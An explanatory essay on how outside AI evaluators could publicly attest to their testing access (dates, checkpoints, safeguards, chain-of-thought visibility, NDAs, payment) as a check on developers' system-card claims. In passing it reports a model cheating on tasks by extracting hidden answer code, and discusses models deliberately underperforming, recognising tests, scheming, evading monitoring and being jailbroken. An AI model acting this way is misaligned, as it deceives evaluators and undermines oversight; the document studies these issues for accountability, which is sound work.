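# Evaluators' statements about their access as a check on AI developers' testing claims

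## What is an evaluator's access attestation, and which claims would it check?

An access attestation is a public statement by an outside evaluator about the conditions under which it tested an AI model. An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the model's developer, and may be a nonprofit, a company or a government institute. The attestation sets out how much time the evaluator had, which version of the model it used, what access and information it received, and what limits there are on what it may publish. AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and several also have outsiders run their own tests. The public learns about this outside testing mainly from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing and risks.

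Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows what readers get without an access attestation. In its overview of outside testing, Google wrote that "specialist independent groups" had run structured evaluations and red teaming (attempts to provoke harmful or unwanted behaviour), using methods the groups chose themselves. Google did not name the groups in the overview, or give the dates of their tests or the hours they spent. It credited the work on chemical and biological risks to "the third party evaluator(s)", so a reader cannot tell whether one organisation did that work or several. Google also did not explain in the overview whether the testers could switch off the model's safeguards, which matters because a model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still be able to. The groups tested a "similar earlier version", not the model Google released.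 Google reported no material change in capability between the two, which may well be true, but it made that comparison itself.

Other developers name at least some of their testers, and the same few organisations recur. METR, a nonprofit that began as a team called ARC Evals, measures what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or abilities from the people overseeing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists Apollo as an outside tester for Anthropic's first long alignment assessment. SecureBio works on biological risks and has a Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025,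 tests for misuse, autonomous behaviour and weak safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. UK AISI and Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

### From contract to system card

An evaluator's work begins with a contract and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what the evaluator may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from such contracts. The company offers every assessor compensation, either money or free use of its models, and promises that it never depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment. METR explains in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations but does take free access and tokens (the units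 of text by which developers meter use).

Evaluators keep strict secrecy before a model's release. UK AISI gives separate code names to each main company and each testing exercise, according to its staff in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know an unreleased model's evaluation timeline, or even which developer made it. An attestation would publish this kind of information, so it would normally have to wait until the model is released.

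Next the developer gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training, which may differ from the version it later releases. The evaluator may get only black-box access, which means sending inputs and receiving outputs without seeing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its internal activity. Some evaluators also get a helpful-only model or access to the chain of thought. A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, so a tester can measure full capability without first getting around refusals. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and it is often hidden from ordinary users. Evaluators who can read it are more likely to catch a model that underperforms on purpose. OpenAI has supplied both kinds of access, but by default it offers models in the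 form it intends for the public and gives more access only when an evaluation requires it.

The tests come next, usually against a deadline. UK AISI plans them in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, staff can spend a week or two on hand-made attacks and some expert probing. The deepest tier can take several weeks and includes full red teaming and sometimes trials of how much a model helps people compared with an internet search. To save time, the institute designs its tests and drafts its report before it receives the model.

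The access window is the calendar period during which an evaluator could use the model before release. Testing time is the number of working days the evaluator spent, which can be much shorter. According to Google's account of its testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, outside groups had black-box access to a February checkpoint for "a number of weeks". Some worked on it full-time, others for one to three days a week. A system card crediting "weeks of outside testing" would have been accurate for all of these groups, even though their testing time differed.

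UK AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are ready earlier and resemble the model due for release. The institute considers it an open scientific question how similar the two must be. Google had to answer the same question when it relied on tests of an earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

When the tests end, the evaluator reports its results to the developer. The developer also gives the evaluator information, including developer assurances, which are statements the evaluator cannot check for itself. Answers to a questionnaire about a company's internal practices are a typical example.

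The developer then writes its own summary for the system card, where a phrase like "external assessment" can refer to very different kinds of work. OpenAI distinguishes three. In an independent evaluation, an outside team tests the model with its own methods. In a methodology review, outsiders read and criticise OpenAI's methods and results. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated the experiments. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys. All three have some value, but only an independent evaluation gives the public a second measurement.

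Sometimes the evaluator also publishes a separate report. US AISI (2024), for instance, published a technical report of more than forty pages on its tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that October. Evaluators often need the developer's consent to publish such reports. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

### What the companies promised

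In July 2023 seven US companies agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", a testing regime for all major releases that would draw on "independent domain experts", and public reports covering their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The text sets no minimum testing time and doesn't specify which version outsiders should see or how deep their access should be. At the time, the Associated Press story in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out the lack of detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

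Sixteen organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, signed a second set of commitments in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, commits signatories to explain "how, if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models. This promise to disclose is the nearest thing in either set to a basis for attestations. It is very easy to keep, because "if at all" allows a company to answer that no outsider takes part, and signatories agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate". A company can still fall short by not answering. Fortune (2025) described Google as potentially in violation when it would not say whether government evaluators had received Gemini 2.5 Pro.

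The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets out the severe risks it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks need not commit a company any more firmly to involving outsiders. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google plans to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", so Google decides when to involve them unless someone else requires it. Legal duties have since been added, but a developer could keep all of the voluntary promises with a paragraph like the one on Gemini 3 Pro.

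### GPT-4 and the first outside evaluations

The practice is recent. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to ARC Evals, then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. According to OpenAI's system card, it probably could not yet. In *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did*, Barnes wrote that ARC was partnering with OpenAI and Anthropic as a third-party evaluator.

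OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that ARC had access to several early versions of the model but not the final one, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. It also said that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could reach a reliable judgment.

The team later tested the released version too. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave the pre-release GPT-4 and the version on sale in March 2023 the same software tools and the same twelve tasks, which ranged from searching files for a password to carrying out a phishing attack. The agents managed only the easiest tasks. But Kinniment and colleagues cautioned that such results don't set an upper limit on the risk from a model, because fine-tuning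 or better tools could turn the same model into a more capable agent. The caution also applied to ARC's early tests, since OpenAI itself said that the improvements in the final version were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited earlier versions.

Despite OpenAI's caveats, many people took the work for an audit. ARC Evals, which had become METR by the end of 2023, corrected the record in 2024 in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. It said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described the projects as informal pilots or research collaborations under NDA. METR said it had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies, no one had formally expected those findings to inform the release decision, and it had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Much of this concerned the terms of the work, which the evaluator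 was in a good position to explain. Publishing the same few paragraphs alongside GPT-4 would have prevented a good deal of confusion.

Also in 2024, a blogger who followed the companies' safety practices argued on an online forum that developers were hardly using external evaluators. The blogger found no sign that METR had special access after the first half of 2023, though many people in AI safety assumed it routinely saw models early. The blogger at first counted only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with any evaluator before release, when Google DeepMind gave limited access to the UK institute. METR's list of its public evaluation reports fits this account, with no entries between GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024. The blogger also warned against counting red teaming as evaluation, because a red-teamer might spend ten hours with a model, while an evaluator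 brings tests that took something like 10,000 hours to build.

The post itself needed a correction. Its author was looking for evidence of outside testing but missed the testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had described deep inside a long technical report. Statements by the testers would have helped Google too, by making this testing easier to find.

### What an attestation covers, and what it leaves out

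In June METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that comes close to an attestation. METR listed what OpenAI had provided: the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. It also disclosed its NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The summary omits only how long METR had access, with no start or end date and no count of working days.

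Readers can compare a statement like this with a system card to check a fairly narrow group of claims: whether the testing took place, who did it, whether it came before the release, how long it lasted, which checkpoint it covered and which safeguards were active. If Google's testers had published one for Gemini 3 Pro, readers could have learned the date of the "similar earlier version" and how many days each group spent on it. They would still have had to rely on Google's claim that the final model was no more capable, since testers can vouch only for the version they used. One participant in a discussion of Gemini 3 on the newsletter thezvi wanted something similar, writing that known testers should be able to "confirm the basic facts" when a model comes out, even if their careful reports take longer.

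That remark separates an attestation from the evaluator's findings, which are slower to produce and much easier to dispute. METR's main result for GPT-5.6 Sol was a time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, beyond 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust, but that uncertainty doesn't affect the fact that METR had the final checkpoint.

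The access statement affects how much readers can rely on the findings. METR based its conclusion that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A reader who knows that the scores came from OpenAI can give the conclusion less weight. Financial auditors have a related practice of publishing a "scope limitation" when they could not obtain evidence they needed. METR similarly wrote that testing before release cannot settle whether future models might learn to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems. How much of this belongs in a standard statement is a matter for disclosure standards such as AEF-1. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

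An attestation describes the access an evaluator had, but people also confuse it with a demand for a minimum amount of access. UK AISI has made demands of that sort, and regards a helpful-only version, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, fine-tuning access and sufficient time as important for high-quality testing. A commenter on the 2024 forum post proposed that at least one person at METR should get access to any model that ten people at a company could use. An evaluator that had only two days of black-box access to an old checkpoint could still publish a complete and truthful attestation, though this would not improve the testing. The developer would only have to let the evaluator describe the existing arrangement.

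## What should an attestation state?

METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol covered nearly everything about METR's access except the dates. No standard settles everything an attestation should state, but a reasonable test for including a condition is whether it could have changed the result. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes most of those conditions in detail. It treats access to the model, information about the model, and time as separate conditions, and concludes that more of one can only partly make up for too little of another. For example, an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs would struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, even with the whole training dataset to read.

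### Time and version

An evaluator with one to three weeks can run public benchmarks and basic red teaming, but according to Charnock and colleagues it will often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. It usually lacks the time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model act as an agent, or rerun tests that failed. A low score after a short evaluation may therefore come from a bug or a poor prompt. More time also makes an evaluator less likely to overstate a danger, because it can repeat a surprising result.

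An attestation should give the first and last day of access, the number of days on which staff tested the model, and the number of testers. Eight people working for one week put in as many hours as one person working for eight weeks, but the one person has far more opportunity to learn from early results and design a better test.

The evaluator should also list each checkpoint it received, with the date. A long access window has a cost here, because the developer may go on changing the model during those weeks. An evaluator that starts early may end up with results for a version quite unlike the released one, while an evaluator that waits for the final version may have only a few days. Readers need to know which of these happened, and who decided that the tested and released versions were similar enough. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google decided. (Whether an outsider can prove which model it tested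 is a separate problem.)

### Twenty business days

The nearest thing to an accepted minimum is 20 business days, from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code for developers that fall under the EU AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues' paraphrase of Appendix 3.4, giving evaluators at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and most evaluation methods. They can only presume that the risks covered are loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Elsewhere they write that the Code "requires" 20 days, which is a much stronger claim than calling 20 days appropriate.

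AEF-1 is a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, written by Conrad Stosz and colleagues for the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's time requirement as "sufficient time for thorough assessment" and gives no number of days. That wording suits evaluations of very different sizes, but it is harder to check than a number.

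Even with a number, whether an evaluation meets the benchmark depends on which days count. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Suppose that METR, which evaluated the model, received its first checkpoint on 10 July and sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. There are 20 weekdays from 10 July to the day before release, which exactly meets the benchmark, but only 17 from 10 July to 1 August, counting both days. If METR described the work as "three weeks" of evaluation, that would be 15 working days. The testing time could be lower still, since staff spend some days waiting for technical fixes or writing up results. And if OpenAI supplied a newer checkpoint partway through, METR had the least time to test the version closest to the released model.

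OpenAI could then report 20 business days and METR 15, and both would be telling the truth. Exact dates would let readers count the days themselves. They would also help researchers. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no frontier company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days of access, but they had only public information and acknowledged that companies may provide more access than they disclose.

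### Safeguards, refusals and reasoning

Developers usually protect a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers. A model might answer 60% of a set of hard virology questions with neither protection and 4% with both. The 60% measures the model's knowledge, while the 4% measures how well the protections held up against one particular tester. A developer that publishes only the 4% makes the model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the protections. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about results that developers report only with safeguards applied.

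The evaluator should state which protections were on for each group of tests. Switching off the classifiers leaves the trained refusals in place, so measuring full capability normally also requires a helpful-only model, which is one trained without those refusals. If that model came from an earlier checkpoint than the main one, the attestation should say so, because the two sets of results then describe different versions. An evaluator that had access only to the helpful-only model can't attest to the safeguards in the public version.

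An attestation should state whether the evaluator could read the model's chain of thought in full, only in summary, or not at all, because this access affects how the evaluator interprets the results. A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the ability, is refusing without saying so, or has recognised a test and is holding back. The answer alone often looks the same in all three cases. Good behaviour is also ambiguous. Apollo Research worried that the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5 might partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being evaluated.

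### Fine-tuning, internal access and query limits

Fine-tuning lets an evaluator see what someone determined to misuse a model could get out of it. This matters most when ordinary users can also fine-tune the model, either because the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or because anyone can download the weights. AEF-1 recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when users have it.

White-box access goes deeper still. It includes the model's activations (the values it computes as it works) and its gradients (which show how small internal changes would alter the output). On models with public weights, researchers have used such access to uncover harmful behaviour that tests of inputs and outputs had missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model by January 2026. Companies have reason to be cautious, because researchers have shown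 that fairly modest internal access can reveal a model's architecture and in some cases help reconstruct its weights. "No internal access" is therefore an ordinary line in an attestation. Readers can still learn from it that the results show only what the evaluator managed to draw out of the model, which may be capable of more.

Query limits get less attention, but their effect is easy to calculate. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a note from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. With the same score on 1,000 questions, the interval would narrow to roughly 81% to 85%. A limit that forces an evaluator to run only a tenth of its questions can therefore hide a real difference between two models, or between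 two versions of one model.

A limit on queries is a bigger problem when failures are rare. If a jailbreak works once in every 200 attempts, an evaluator that can make only 50 attempts has a 78% chance of never seeing it work (0.995 to the power of 50). With 1,000 attempts, the chance of missing it falls below 1%. A malicious user can easily make 1,000 attempts in a few weeks. Access to log-probabilities, the likelihoods a model assigns to each possible next token, can reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs, because the evaluator can estimate directly how likely an answer is instead of sampling repeatedly. An attestation should give the query limit and state whether it forced the evaluator to cut any tests.

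### Information, logs, money and permission to publish

Developers can also share information that doesn't appear in the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues sort it into training data, deployment settings, the developer's own test results, and safety measures. Some of it immediately changes how an evaluator interprets a result. For example, a model might fail to answer a dangerous question because of its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it), and an evaluator that hasn't seen the prompt could mistake this for ignorance.

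Some information reaches evaluators only as an assurance from the developer. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI assured it that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was useful, but METR would have needed the internal reports and transcripts to check it. An attestation should separate the documents an evaluator read from the assurances it accepted. The amount of material a developer shares is also a poor guide to what the evaluator read, since an evaluator with five days is unlikely to get through a long file.

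An evaluator working through a developer's servers should state whether the developer kept the test prompts, who could read them, and whether the developer promised not to train on them, though that promise would itself be a developer assurance. Developers have a legitimate interest in logging who connected and what they did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes logging among the ways to catch evaluators who stray beyond the agreed review or misuse their access. But the same logs may contain test questions that the evaluator keeps private so that no model can train on them. ISED warns that developers can use released test sets to generate further training data, and they could in principle do the same with a private set in their logs. The next model would then score better or behave more safely on that test without having improved much elsewhere.

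Payment can influence which tests an evaluator chooses and how it words its findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, sets conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies, including that they take no reward that depends on the findings and have no other significant business with the company. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers the Forum's earlier rules in AEF-1 far too weak. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 cannot deal with future access, which a developer can use to pressure an evaluator that hopes to be invited back.

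The criticism about future access is hard to answer. Any evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has an interest in keeping its access, and disclosing that interest doesn't remove it. The other gaps are easier to fill, because an evaluator can list payments, free credits, job offers, past employment and any promise of access to the next model.

A favourable report is weaker evidence if the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one. The attestation should therefore state whether an NDA applied, who at the developer reviewed the text, whether the developer could refuse publication, and whether it asked for cuts.

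Most such lists leave out who operated the model. In a 2025 joint exercise of government AI institutes, Kenya's institute built new tests for fraud, phishing and impersonation and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models, and according to the published reports, the institute leading the exercise ran Kenya's tasks. Canada, a much richer country, also has no documented model runs in the network's three joint exercises. Both institutes did substantial work, but a line such as "ten institutes tested the model" would mislead readers about how many had used it.

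### What the standards ask evaluators to publish

Most existing standards cover either what a developer should provide or how an evaluator should report its method. Few combine the two by asking the evaluator to state publicly what access it received.

AEF-1 belongs mainly to the first group. The Forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Under AEF-1, evaluators should at minimum be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally they should see its internals. They should also have enough computing power for exploratory tests, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Where relevant, they should receive system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities. The standard's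 publishing provisions include transparency about methods and disclosure of any ownership by a competitor. Adan and colleagues compared eight evaluations involving African participants with the standard and found that none had documented all the minimum conditions for those participants. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would have done so.

Charnock and colleagues also cover what developers provide, combining their categories into three Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

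| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers the evaluator can switch on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and raw token scores; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; full access to classifiers |
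| Training data | Excluded sources, included topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, the specification of intended behaviour, areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents of datasets, and how the developer selected and filtered them |
| Deployment | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions | Non-public tool and data settings, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
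| Developer's own tests | Assertions about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts, analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safety measures | List of measures, design and performance of filters, refusal logic | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, safety datasets, rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

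They suggest Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, Level 2 for significant jumps in capability, and Level 3 for still larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. They think developers could offer Level 2 today. They also match the levels to the EU Code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, though they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently.

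The levels are useful shorthand, but they don't adequately replace the individual items. Charnock and colleagues describe Level 1 as involving "minimal time", too little to rerun tests or design new ones, yet the table gives it the same 20-day minimum as Level 2. Companies may also mix levels. If an evaluator had Level 2 access to the model, but for only six days and with almost no background information, "Level 2" would overstate the evaluator's overall access.

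Guidance from government institutes is aimed more at evaluators. *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, include their objectives in their reports, and document every change they make to a test along the way, with the reason and the effect. This record would help readers spot an evaluator that kept adjusting its prompts until it got the answer it wanted. But the guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps people, which make up much of the work outside evaluators do before a release.

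ISED has the clearest list of what evaluators should disclose: the purpose of the test, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The list omits testing time and level of access, so an evaluator could follow the note without mentioning that it had the model for three days. ISED also explains what to withhold, such as dangerous datasets, working jailbreaks and private test questions. Hardly any of this would prevent an evaluator from attesting to its access, because an attacker gains very little from learning that a test lasted 13 days or that the filters were off.

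Even ordinary reports of test results leave out a lot. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for putting published results into a common format and applies it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Differences in access could explain some of those gaps, but readers can't tell without a record of that access. Each card usefully labels the evaluator's relationship to the developer as first-party, third-party or collaborative, but "third-party" applies equally to a two-day test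 and a two-month one.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter comes closest to asking for an attestation. Its signatories want evaluators embedded in companies to disclose how they worked, what they found, what access they had and on what terms, and they want the companies to help make this possible. But the letter contains principles rather than a form, and it concerns embedded evaluators. A form for other outside evaluations could be very short.

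### A model attestation

In this invented example, Evaluator E has tested Model M for Developer D.

- E had access to M from 2 to 27 March 2026 (20 weekdays). Three staff tested it on 13 of those days, and E operated the model itself. D released M on 7 April.
- E tested checkpoints it received on 2 and 18 March. It did not test the released version, which D states differs only in its refusal training.
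- E ran its capability tests with classifiers off and its safeguard tests with classifiers on.
- E had a helpful-only version of the 2 March checkpoint only.
- E could read the full chain of thought in every test.
- E had no fine-tuning access, log-probabilities or other internal access. It asked for fine-tuning, and D declined.
- D's query limit forced E to cut its cyber tests from ten runs per task to four.
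- D supplied the system prompt and a summary of its own results. E could not check the summary.
- D logged E's prompts and promised not to train on them. E cannot verify this.
- D gave E free access and no other payment. No one who worked on the evaluation has been employed by D or has a job offer from it.
- E signed an NDA. D reviewed this statement and could have blocked it, but asked for no changes.

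## How much time and access have outside testers reported?

Most published figures for outside testing before a release fall between a few days and three weeks. They are scattered across system cards, evaluators' reports and footnotes. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 post by the blogger miclchen, lists thirteen entries. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did the initial research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The post advises readers to check the original sources for anything they need verified.

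The entries for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 match the original sources, METR's report on the first model and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the second. The figures for o1-mini, o1-preview, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.5 rely on quotations in the compilation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR evaluated o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 in partnership with their developers, but gives no durations.

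Two of the thirteen entries don't measure access. For GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed only the start of its recruitment of outside experts, about seven months before launch. For GPT-4o, it reported red teaming from early March to late June 2024, which continued past the model's launch on 13 May. It didn't state how long any one tester had.

METR has since published statements on several newer Claude models. METR (2026) reported 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 through an API, which lets software send prompts to a model. Three weeks later, METR (2026) reported the same length of access for Claude Opus 5.5. In June, METR (2026) had listed API testing among its evidence on Claude Mythos 5 but gave no duration. In November, METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September. The table also includes METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and the outside tests in Anthropic's *System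 Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | Version and access | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | METR | 28 August to 9 September 2024 | Not in the quotation | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| o1-preview | METR | 3 to 9 September 2024 | Not in the quotation | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Most of the work in one week | Not in the quotation | METR, quoted by miclchen |
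| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | "Two weeks"; first checkpoint 4 November 2025, draft report 14 November | Two checkpoints, the second final; visible reasoning | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November 2025 | Early snapshot | UK AISI, in a text printed by Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One-week window, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Not stated | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 | Two pre-release checkpoints | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
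| Claude Mythos 5 | METR | None in its list of evidence | API access | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint, version without guardrails, raw chain of thought | METR |
| Claude Opus 5 | UK AISI | Not stated | Early checkpoints; full chain of thought and no external classifiers in misalignment tests | UK AISI, in a text printed by Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs | About 100 hours and about 16 hours | Earlier snapshot, safeguards on | Anthropic |
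| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | API access with visible reasoning | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | API access | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Observations dated 23 September 2026 | Early snapshot, API access | METR |

The compilation also lists access periods for o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which range from three working days to three weeks. The longest period it lists is METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before the release.

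### Calendar days and testing days

Several of these testers had less working time than the figures suggest. CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, but Anthropic confirms only two or three days of red-teaming. UK AISI's eight days with the same model began on a Thursday, so they included only six weekdays. (Eight working days would have run until 24 November, the day of the release.) SecureBio's dates for GPT-5.5 also include six weekdays, in which it assessed two checkpoints. METR had o1-preview for five weekdays.

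None of the durations in the table reaches the EU Code's 20 business days. According to miclchen, the AEF-1 standard also includes this figure: "at least 20 business days are often necessary" for substantially novel systems. This is weaker than a requirement, but it gives readers a more definite benchmark than "sufficient time".

Hours worked measure effort better than the length of a testing window, and Anthropic reported them for two contractors that attacked Claude Opus 5's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the example tasks, using prompts written for that task. 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none. Neither found a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many tasks. Someone who read only that result would probably give the two tests equal weight, though Trajectory Labs spent about six times as long.

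METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the most detailed account of how testers' time is spent. METR received an early checkpoint on Tuesday 4 November 2025. The next day it gained access to the model's visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model and the company. A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November, and on 11 November told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

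METR describes this period as two weeks. The dates in the log span nine weekdays, and only three of them, 12 to 14 November, fall on or after the day of OpenAI's warning. METR collected its results after the warning, except those it labels as coming from the early checkpoint. Work may have continued past 14 November, because the report came out on 19 November. Even so, a reader who saw only "two weeks" would overestimate how long METR had to produce its main results.

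The log also shows that METR could see the model's reasoning only through connections without zero data retention, a condition most summaries leave out. On those connections, the developer could keep copies of METR's prompts and the model's answers. METR examined reasoning in only 81 runs, possibly to protect its private tests. It found no sign in those runs that the model was underperforming on purpose, but it called the sample very limited and drew no confident conclusion.

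METR relied on developer assurances for much of the rest. For example, OpenAI said that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance.

Time with the model matters less when most of the evidence comes from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR supplemented this evidence with its own tests over 10 business days. Another 10 days would have done little to check the 212 scores unless METR had spent the time rerunning the benchmarks.

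An evaluator can also run out of hard enough tests before its time with a model ends. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. Longer access helps only if the evaluator has staff free to build those tasks.

METR may have been short of staff in September 2026. It published its Mythos 5.1 summary on 1 September and its Opus 5.5 summary on 22 September, and dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September. Work on the last two models probably overlapped, so readers can't judge the effort behind "10 business days" without knowing how many people worked on each. The Mythos 5.2 observations concerned an early snapshot and were nearly seven weeks old when they appeared on 9 November. METR gave the date of the observations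 at the top of its summary and directed readers to a newer assessment.

### Deeper access without dates

Evaluators with deeper access haven't consistently disclosed more about their testing time, even when the evaluator and the developer stayed the same.

In June 2026, METR reported more access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the version without guardrails, than it had to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. It published a log of eight dated entries about the older model but no dates for its work on the newer one. Confidentiality terms probably don't fully explain the difference, because both times METR worked under a standard NDA and OpenAI reviewed the text. The Sol post is much shorter, and METR may simply have dropped the appendix that held the log.

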